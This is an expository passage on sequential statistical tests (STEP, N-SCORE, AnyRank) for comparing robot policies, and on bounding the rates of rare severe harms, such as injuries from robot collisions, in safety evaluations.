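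Sequential tests let experimenters check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies when each trial either succeeds or fails. The experimenter sets a maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, the two policies' success counts determine whether STEP declares a winner or continues. If their success rates are too close, the test reaches the maximum without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

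A later test, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit and other scores between 0 and 1. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new version's score, r₀ is the old version's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program chooses before it receives the two scores. The test declares the new version better when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

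If the new version is no better, each multiplication leaves the evidence the same or lower on average. Evidence that starts at 1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test lasts. The experimenter can therefore check after every pair and stop at any time.

The 100 invented layouts from the McNemar example can be scored 1 for each episode without a collision and 0 for each with one. If ξ is always 0.5, the evidence grows by half whenever only the shielded version avoids a collision, and halves whenever only the plain one does. After 15 layouts of the first kind and 3 of the second, the evidence is 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5³, or about 55. It would have reached 20 by the sixteenth of these 18 layouts, whatever their order. N-SCORE saves more trials by adjusting ξ to the results so far.

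Snyder and colleagues applied these tests to Toyota study data from five physical and five simulated tasks. The table shows how many episodes each method would have used. If a method reached no decision on a task, the count includes all of that task's episodes.

| | Fixed number | N-SCORE, success only | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 500 | 388 | 376 | 286 |
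| Simulated | 2,000 | 1,488 | 1,280 | 598 |

Partial credit reduced the required sample size the most, but it measures which policy makes more progress on average, not which one completes the task more often. A similar score for harm would compare average severity, so a shield that prevented many small nudges but caused one hard blow could get the better score.

Early stopping also tends to make the measured effect too large, because the test stops when the difference happens to look big. In addition, a trial that stops as soon as the fall in collisions is clear may have far too few episodes to measure the shield's effect on task success. The experimenter can avoid this by continuing until there are enough episodes to assess both collisions and task success.

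AnyRank extends N-SCORE to more than two policies. The eight versions in the previous section's mug experiment would form 28 pairs, and an equal Bonferroni split would leave each pair an error allowance of less than 0.2%. AnyRank also first divides the total allowance among the pairs, but when it decides one pair, it passes that pair's allowance on to the undecided ones. It chooses which policy to run next, favouring policies in undecided comparisons with a large allowance. In a comparison of four policies on physical robots, it needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni method.

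AnyRank can also use a prior guess at the ranking, for example from simulation. A wrong guess doesn't increase the error rate. Even a good guess may save only a few trials. On a towel-folding task, AnyRank needed 195 trials with a good guess and 204 without one. If the data are insufficient, AnyRank leaves some policies unranked.

The guarantees of STEP, N-SCORE and AnyRank assume independent trials, so they would be unreliable if an experimenter ran 48 episodes in each of a few scenes. The experimenter could instead use a new scene for every pair of episodes. With N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1, the experimenter could also treat the average result in each scene as one observation, but a benchmark with 13 scenes would then provide only 13 observations.

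### Rare severe harms

Even a large trial may record none of the most serious accidents. After n episodes without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true accident rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that a robot injures someone in fewer than one episode in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 independent episodes without an injury, or about 4,700 if one injury occurs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million episodes without an injury. At two minutes each, one robot would have to run continuously for more than 11 years.

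Simulation can supply enough trials, but its violation rates may not match those of the physical robot, as Peng and colleagues found with ManiGuard. Another option is to count milder events, such as small displacements, which happen more often. This assumes that the shield reduces mild and severe events by the same proportion, which was not the case in Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards. The median displacement was 147.7 mm without a shield and 32.5 mm among the collisions that remained when the gripper, wrist and forearm were guarded. A count of all collisions would have understated the benefit of that shield, and could overstate the benefit of another.

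Researchers can also stage the dangerous situation. Suppose a dummy hand enters the robot's path in 60 runs, and the robot never touches it. The true contact rate in that situation is then below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If a hand enters the path in one ordinary job out of 1,000, contact would occur in fewer than about 5 jobs per 100,000. But the staged runs don't show how often hands enter the path in ordinary jobs, and a person may reach in faster than the dummy did or from a direction that nobody tested.
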